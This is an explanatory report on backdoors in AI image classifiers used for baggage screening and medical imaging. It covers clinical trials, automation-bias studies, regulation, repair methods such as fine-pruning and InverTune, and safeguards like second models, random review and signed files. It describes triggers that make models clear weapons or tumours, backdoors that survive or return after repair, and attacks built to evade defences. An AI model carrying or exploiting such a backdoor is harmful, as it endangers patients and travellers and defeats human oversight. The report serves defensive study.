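
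### When the software decides who looks

The harm from a false "normal" result depends on how the hospital uses it. Triage software moves scans that appear urgent to the top of a radiologist's list. If a backdoor makes the software miss a bleed in the brain, a radiologist still reads the scan, but perhaps hours later, when treatment may be less effective.

In breast screening, software can determine how many people read a scan. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores.

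With AI, the number of readings fell by 44 per cent, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, covered interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the trial found no sign that using AI had caused more cancers to be missed. Because the trial was designed to test ordinary performance, it did not include backdoor triggers.

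In such a programme, a false low score means that only one radiologist reads the mammogram. Suppose 100 women have cancer, the first radiologist finds 75 of the cancers, and a second would find 10 more. If a backdoor gives all 100 mammograms a low score, the programme misses those 10. If the low scores also make the first radiologist less attentive, so that he finds only 60, the programme misses 25 cancers it would otherwise have found.

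Some certified products work without a radiologist. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which writes final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. ChestLink correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones.

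ChestLink cleared only a small share of normal X-rays because it leaves every doubtful image to a radiologist. A backdoor could bypass this safeguard by making the model classify a diseased lung as normal with high confidence. The radiologist, who would be most likely to catch the error, would then not see the image, just as screeners who review only alarms would not see a weapon that the software missed.

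In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes without needing a specialist to interpret them. A patient who tests negative is due for another test in 12 months, so a false negative could go uncorrected for a year unless the patient noticed symptoms or saw an eye doctor for another reason.

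### Whether radiologists catch the error

Radiology has more direct evidence than baggage screening about how often people correct a false "normal" result. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays, with and without results that supposedly came from AI. Some of these results were deliberately wrong.

When the supposed AI reported a cancerous X-ray as normal, the radiologists missed the cancer in 33 per cent of readings. Without AI, they missed it in about 3 per cent of readings of the same images. With the AI, the error rate was lower, at 27 per cent, when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result rather than keep it in the patient's file. Some of them may have been reluctant to leave a record of disagreeing with the software.

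In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms with invented advice. The most experienced group chose the correct category of suspicion 82 per cent of the time when the advice was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Experience gave only partial protection, though a wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

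Both experiments were small, and radiologists may behave differently when a patient's health is at stake. Participants also received wrong advice more often than they would from a good clinical system, which could have made them more suspicious. After months of reliable results, radiologists might trust a rare false "normal" even more. Still, radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment found about two-thirds of the cancers that the software had supposedly cleared, which they would have no opportunity to do with an autonomous product.

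### What regulators ask about poisoned data

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA lists data poisoning among the threats that manufacturers should consider and warns that maliciously altered data could affect medical diagnosis. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their security testing addresses the risks that AI adds. FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft doesn't prescribe a test for hidden triggers.

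US law requires makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, plan for newly discovered vulnerabilities, and provide a list of the device's software components. This list could reveal that a product uses a compromised software package, but not what a model had learned from poisoned images.

Updates are a particular concern because the FDA lets manufacturers describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan" and, once it has approved the plan, make those changes without a new application. These changes can include retraining on new hospital data. The plan must specify how the manufacturer will test the updated model, but a backdoored model would pass a test that measures only accuracy on ordinary scans.

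The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to develop software, including its information security, according to the state of the art and to protect it against unauthorised access. These duties cover an intruder who replaces a model file. They apply less clearly to an employee or data supplier who has permission to contribute images, and the regulation doesn't mention poisoned training data.

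The AI Act fills part of that gap. Its 2024 text lists the Medical Device Regulation, unlike the aviation security rules, among the laws whose products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Article 15's provisions on data poisoning and manipulated pretrained components would therefore cover most diagnostic AI that needs approval from an independent assessor, but they don't apply yet.

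Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA's guidance and both European laws for not requiring specific adversarial tests. They are right about the European laws in a narrow sense, because Article 15 does not specify which tests a manufacturer must run or what result would be good enough.

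## Removing a backdoor and limiting the damage

The safest response to a backdoor is to discard the model and train a new one from data and software that the owner trusts. Often the owner can't do that, because the supplier holds the training data or retraining costs too much. Tests may also only raise a suspicion of a backdoor, which may not justify scrapping a working system. The owner can instead repair the model, or keep using it in a system where wrongly reporting an object as safe does limited harm.

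### Three kinds of repair

Reese and colleagues divide the repairs that TrojAI's research teams tried into rejecting suspect inputs, cleaning inputs and correcting the model.

A rejection system leaves the model unchanged but discards its answer when an image looks suspicious. A team led by the company Peraton altered clean images in many ways and recorded how the model's outputs changed. If a new image produces a very different pattern of changes, the system rejects it. This approach suits screening because a rejected bag can go to an officer, just like a bag that raised an alarm. However, officers have extra work whenever the system rejects a harmless bag.

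Input cleaning alters every image before it reaches the model to try to destroy any trigger. Researchers at Boston University blurred images or filtered out the finest detail, since many triggers are small, sharp patterns. Blurring could also erase the edge of a thin blade, and it would probably leave larger triggers, such as a printed T-shirt or an umbrella, recognisable. Feng and colleagues designed a trigger for medical images that lies in the image's broadest patterns, which such a filter keeps.

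Model correction tries to remove a backdoor by changing the model's weights. In one method, called selective amnesia, the owner retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it can perform neither its normal task nor the attacker's. The owner then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images.

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity. For a backdoored model, it is:

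Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

The table shows results for street sign classifiers. ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy means accuracy on clean inputs. For a model without a backdoor, only the accuracy ratio counts.

| Method | Attack success after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
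|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspect images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(For the last method, the TrojAI report gives 0.94 in its text and 0.97 in a table. The other figures in the row fit 0.94.)

The score of 0.52 may be barely better than doing nothing. An owner who did nothing would score 1 on every clean model and 0 on every backdoored one. That averages 0.5 if half the models are backdoored, which is consistent with the scores in the table.

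The research institute SRI developed the other two methods in the table. It trained a separate network on 288 sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. The network compares the signals that an image produces inside the classifier with those from 300 reference images. It then either rejects the image or adjusts the signals so that the classifier gives the right label. The 7 per cent result is good, but the method has to be trained on models known to have backdoors, and the ones SRI used all had patch triggers. In a related test, attack success rose from 18 to 29 per cent when the reference images were of a different kind.

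Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. A repair can reduce the danger, but the owner can't be certain that the model is clean.

### Pruning and retraining, step by step

One of the earliest repairs shows how a backdoor can survive. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, relied on the earlier finding that some neurons in a backdoored network are active only when the trigger is present. Their method has four steps:

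1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron and measure accuracy on clean images.
3. Repeat until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4 per cent.
4. Retrain the remaining network on clean images to recover the lost accuracy.

Pruning usually begins by removing neurons that neither clean nor triggered images activate, which has no effect. It then removes neurons that respond mainly to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls sharply. After that, it starts to remove neurons used for the normal task, and the owner stops when accuracy falls. In the three systems that Liu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate fell sharply after they removed 68 to 82 per cent of the neurons in the pruned layer.

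It might seem simpler to skip the pruning and only retrain, but the toy scanner from earlier shows why that can fail. Its hazard score can be written as:

z = −3 + 6h − 8n, where n = max(0, h + t − 1)

The neuron n is active only when the weapon (h = 1) and the trigger (t = 1) are both present. In each training step, the weight −8 changes in proportion to n. However long the owner retrains on clean images, the weight stays at −8, because t is 0 in those images and n is therefore 0 for every bag, with or without a weapon.

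The table shows how often the attack still worked after each kind of repair.

| System | No repair | Retraining only | Pruning, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

The combined method lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack was the hardest to remove, partly because any wrong label counted as a success. A smuggler needs one particular wrong label, so the remaining 29 per cent success rate may overstate how often his attack would still work. But if a repaired scanner had a similar rate, it would still pass more than a quarter of the weapons with the trigger.

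An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that its normal and hidden behaviour use the same neurons. When Liu and colleagues pruned a face recognition network of this kind, its accuracy on clean images fell below 23 per cent before the backdoor weakened. Retraining helps more in this case, because clean images activate the neurons that the backdoor uses, so retraining changes those neurons. After both pruning and retraining, the attack on face recognition no longer worked, but the attack on traffic signs still succeeded 37 per cent of the time.

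### Repairs that only look complete

A low attack success rate after a repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that brief retraining on a little poisoned data restored the backdoor in models that several leading methods had apparently repaired. The same retraining did not create a backdoor in clean models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in pruning-based repairs of models that combine images and text. If an owner repairs a model and then accepts updates from the same untrustworthy source, the attacker may therefore find it easier to restore the backdoor than it was to plant it.

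Repairs can also harm a model in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair tested on photographs in 100 classes. The repair succeeded by the usual measures, cutting the attack success rate to 0.05 per cent and raising overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points. But in each of three repetitions, accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points.

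The change in overall accuracy is a weighted average of the changes in each class:

Overall change = Σ (share of test images in the class × change in accuracy for the class)

Suppose a scanner distinguishes 50 kinds of object, with equal numbers of test images, and a repair lowers its accuracy on knives by 25 points. Overall accuracy falls by only half a point, and gains on bottles and laptops could cancel that. The repair would have removed the backdoor but made it easier for anyone to get a knife past the scanner, including people who never knew the trigger. Song and colleagues did not test weapons, but they found that the classes that lost accuracy varied between repairs and were not limited to the attacker's target. An owner therefore has to retest the scanner on every dangerous object after a repair. TrojAI's fidelity score would not reveal the problem, since it also uses overall accuracy.

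In 2025, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that 73 per cent of the defences had been tested only on easy datasets, either handwritten digits or the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments, some of them on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Two defences kept the attack success rate consistently low across datasets, but on ImageNet they also reduced accuracy on clean images to almost zero, which made the models useless.

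The best result on ImageNet came from Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the training data instead of repairing a finished model. It kept clean accuracy at about 71 per cent and attack success below 1 per cent for three kinds of trigger. But on a smaller dataset with 100 classes, its average accuracy was only 9 to 13 per cent. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some look worse than they are. But an owner without the expertise to tune a defence might get similar results.

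Many of the defences also lowered accuracy on models that had no backdoor. An owner who only suspects a backdoor therefore risks repairing a clean model, which can make it miss more real hazards and brings no benefit.

### InverTune, a repair for models that match images and text

Many newer systems use CLIP, a model that compares pictures with phrases, as a component. It is harder to repair than an ordinary classifier because it has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker's target could be almost any phrase. *InverTune*, which Sun, Li and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes a repair for such models. The owner needs no poisoned examples and doesn't have to know the target in advance.

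InverTune first identifies the attacker's target label. It computes one faint pattern that makes the model mislabel as many images as possible. In a backdoored model, the wrong answers tend to concentrate on the target label, whereas they should be spread over many labels in a clean one. In a test where the target was "mushroom", the pattern raised the share of images given that label by 97 percentage points. The next largest increase was 2 points, for "agaric", a type of mushroom.

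The next step is trigger inversion, a search for a small change that makes the model give the target label. The altered image is:

New image = m × pattern + (1 − m) × original image

The mask m determines how much of the pattern appears at each pixel. The search looks for a pattern and a small mask that together produce the target label while keeping the picture close to the original. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the attacker's, as long as it activates the same backdoor. The reconstructed triggers worked 76 to 91 per cent of the time.

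Finally, InverTune finds the neurons that respond most differently to images with and without the reconstructed trigger. It retrains only those neurons so that they respond nearly the same way to both versions. Another loss term keeps the model's normal matches between images and text close to what they were.

The table shows the results for BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, on ImageNet photographs.

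| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary retraining | 54.2% | 86.0% |
| PAR, the best earlier method tested | 51.0% | 17.8% |
| InverTune | 55.3% | 0.5% |

Sun and colleagues tested InverTune against six attacks, and it reduced their success rates to between 0.02 and 1.02 per cent. They also tested two attacks designed to resist it. One made the reconstructed trigger much less effective, but InverTune's final step still reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. The results are strong, but developers who test their own defence may not think of the attack that would defeat it.

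The method depends heavily on finding the right target label. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave it the unrelated label "bee", the attack still succeeded 79 per cent of the time. With "agaric", which is close in meaning to the real target, it succeeded only 1 per cent of the time.

Searching for the backdoor's target label may be less informative and less necessary in a system that screens for hazards. If the only labels are "weapon" and "safe", every mislabelled weapon becomes "safe" even in a clean model, so a concentration of errors in that label is not evidence of a backdoor. But the owner already knows that "safe" is the label an attacker would want, and could start by reconstructing a trigger for it. Nobody has shown that this works for weapons or tumours. The attacks in these tests caused images of any kind to receive the target label, while a smuggler might use a trigger that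 affects only knives.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Most repairs rely on rules of thumb that an attacker can learn to get around. Certified methods come with a proof that a prediction cannot change as long as the attack stays within stated limits. Reese and colleagues recommend more work on certified methods, such as randomised smoothing, which adds random noise during training.

A vote among models is a simple example of how a guarantee can work. Suppose a developer divides the training images into 50 separate sets, trains one model on each and uses the majority answer. Each poisoned image is in only one set, so ten poisoned images can corrupt at most ten models. If 45 of the 50 models would have labelled a particular knife with the trigger as a weapon when trained on clean data, at least 35 still will after the poisoning, so the majority will identify the knife as a weapon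 whatever the trigger looks like.

The guarantee no longer holds at 20 poisoned images, which could split the models' votes 25 to 25. It is also weaker for objects that are hard to recognise, because fewer models identify them correctly even without poisoning. Each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so if the whole collection has 500 images of weapons, each model gets about ten, which is probably too few to make a good detector.

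Other certificates hold only for certain kinds of trigger, instead of up to a certain number of poisoned images. Abbasi and colleagues describe certification as a guarantee for a restricted family of triggers, such as small patches. A certificate for small patches doesn't cover a warped image, a pattern spread over a whole scan, or a person standing under an umbrella. A certificate that assumes honest training on partly poisoned data also doesn't protect against a supplier who alters the finished weights.

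### A second, independent model

Since no repair is certain to work, an owner can design the system on the assumption that the model may be compromised. One way is to run every image through a second model. Suppose a backdoored detector misses 95 of 100 weapons with the trigger, and a clean one misses 15, with no connection between their errors. The result depends on how the owner combines them:

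| Rule for raising an alarm | Weapons with the trigger that get through |
|---|---|
| Either detector finds a weapon | 14 in 100 |
| Both detectors must find a weapon | 96 in 100 |

Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, which may appeal to a busy checkpoint, but it lets an attacker who has compromised either one clear a weapon. If an alarm from either detector is enough, the attacker has to defeat both, but there are more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless bags, and their errors are unrelated, officers would have to check 19 per cent of harmless bags.

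The second model helps only if the same attack is unlikely to have reached both. Two companies that use the same public dataset can both train their models on the same poisoned images. Two detectors built on the same pretrained backbone can inherit the same backdoor, even if different companies adapted them. If one supplier provides both models, a single insider may be able to alter both. Suppose each source has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. With no shared data, backbone or supplier, the chance that both models have a backdoor is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If they share a backbone, the chance is at least 1 in 100. Even when two models have separate backdoors, one trigger would probably not activate both unless the same attacker planted them.

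A buyer can't use brand names to establish this independence. Suppliers would have to disclose where their data and pretrained components came from, and many may regard that information as a trade secret.

Disagreements between the models can also help investigators identify a backdoor's trigger. If one detector repeatedly clears bags in which the other finds a weapon, and those bags contain a similar harmless object, investigators can test whether that object is the trigger.

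### Random human review

The cheapest protection against an unknown trigger may be for people to look at some of the images that raised no alarm. Suppose the software clears a weapon with the trigger every time. If officers review a random 5 per cent of the images without an alarm, and spot 80 per cent of the weapons in them, the chance of catching one passage is:

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4 per cent

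For n independent passages, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. The table shows this for three levels of review.

| Passages with a weapon | 5% reviewed | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 18% | 34% | 58% |
| 20 | 56% | 81% | 97% |
| 50 | 87% | 98% | almost 100% |

A 5 per cent review rate does little to stop a single attack, since 24 attempts in 25 succeed. It is much more effective against a smuggling ring that uses the same trigger every week. After 17 passages, the ring is more likely than not to have had a courier caught, but an average of 24 weapons would get through before officers found the first.

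The extra work is moderate. If a checkpoint screens 100,000 bags and the software flags a tenth of them, officers would review 4,500 of the 90,000 unflagged images.

The calculation depends on officers paying attention to images that almost never contain a weapon. If they spotted only half of the weapons, the chance of a catch in 20 passages would fall from 56 to 40 per cent. Mixing these images with ones that raised an alarm, without marking which are which, might help. The random selection also has to run outside the screening software, because an attacker who has altered the software could make it leave out the bags with the trigger.

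Finding a weapon that the system reported as safe exposes the backdoor only if somebody investigates the miss instead of treating it as an ordinary error. Staff could remove harmless objects from the bag one at a time, scanning it again after each removal. If the alarm sounds after an object is removed, that object may be a trigger, or it may have been covering the weapon.

The same arithmetic applies when radiologists reread a random sample of scans that software has filed as normal. The review would probably come too late for many of the patients whose disease the software missed, but it could reveal the problem before the software harms many more.

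### Data records, signed files and updates

Repair and review deal with a backdoor after someone has planted it. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several protections, including sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, filtering inputs and monitoring the running system.

Provenance is a record of where something came from and who has changed it. For training data, it would identify who supplied and labelled each image, and when. If an inspector finds one poisoned image, they can use the record to find everything else from that source. Without it, the developer may have to discard the whole collection.

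Software can also screen images before training. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that represents triggers and objects separately. If it has learned a trigger on stop signs, it can recognise the same trigger on a yield sign. That would help against an attacker who moves a known trigger from one type of weapon to another, but a completely new trigger is harder to detect. The researchers tested the filter on small photographs and traffic signs.

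Data checks can't find a backdoor that someone adds to the finished model. To detect one, the owner needs to check that the file is the one the supplier released. The supplier computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and uses a secret key to produce a digital signature of the hash. Before loading the model, the scanner recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature with the supplier's public key. If they don't match, it doesn't load the file. This check is stronger than checking a version number.

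A signature proves who signed a model file and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest supplier can sign a model that already contains a backdoor. If the system checks the signature only when it loads the model, it won't detect changes that someone later makes to the model in memory.

Each update needs the same checks. An owner can run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks and examine every item that the old version flagged and the new one cleared. Installing the update at a few sites first limits the damage, and keeping the old signed file lets the owner go back to it. But delaying an update may also leave a real weakness unfixed for longer.

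| Measure | What it can reveal or stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Other images from a source known to be bad | The first poisoned images from a trusted source |
| Signed model file | A file that someone replaced or altered after signing | A backdoor planted before signing |
| Comparing old and new versions | Lost accuracy on one hazard, or suspicious disagreements | A trigger that never appears during the comparison |
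| Decision log | Past decisions that a newly discovered trigger may have affected | Everything, until someone discovers the backdoor |

### Tracing a discovery back to past decisions

An owner may discover a backdoor years after installing the model. To find out what harm it did, the owner needs a log that records, for each decision, the image, the hash of the model file, the model's scores, the alarm threshold and any human decision. The hash identifies which version of the model was used, since several versions may have been in use at different sites.

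Suppose a hospital learns that one version of its software reports diseased lungs as normal when a certain mark is present. With a complete log, it can select the scans that this version cleared, search them for the mark and ask radiologists to reread the matches first. If it kept only the final reports, it might have to recall every patient whose scan was reported as normal. An airport can't retrieve a weapon that has already passed through security, but it can use its log to find out when and where the trigger appeared, and perhaps identify the people who used it.

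Keeping images for years is expensive and creates a privacy risk, particularly for medical scans. Hospitals usually have to keep scans anyway, but a checkpoint would have to decide how long to store pictures of people's belongings in case they are needed for a later investigation.

### Binding duties and official advice

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which contains the rules on data poisoning and pretrained components mentioned earlier, will bind developers of high-risk systems. It also requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent and detect them.

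These requirements are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as some biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act affects airport screening equipment only indirectly, as described earlier.

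The Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Developers and users will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A backdoor may stay hidden for years, so an owner who wants to trace past decisions would have to keep records for longer than six months.

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines the main attacks on machine learning and describes the known defences and their limits. It is a reference work and imposes no duties, but a buyer and a supplier can use its definitions to agree on what "data poisoning" or "backdoor" means.

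The US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published more practical advice in *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It recommends that organisations use reliable data sources, track where their data comes from, check it with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. It also warns about the lapsed-domain attack on public datasets described earlier. The guidance is voluntary. Because it concentrates on data, following it would not stop a supplier from planting a backdoor directly in the weights.

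A buyer can make such advice binding by writing it into the purchase contract. The contract could require signed files, disclosure of the datasets and backbone, notice before every update, and access to the model for independent testing. Large buyers such as national aviation authorities and hospital groups are best placed to insist on these terms, while a single school buying gun-detection software may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.
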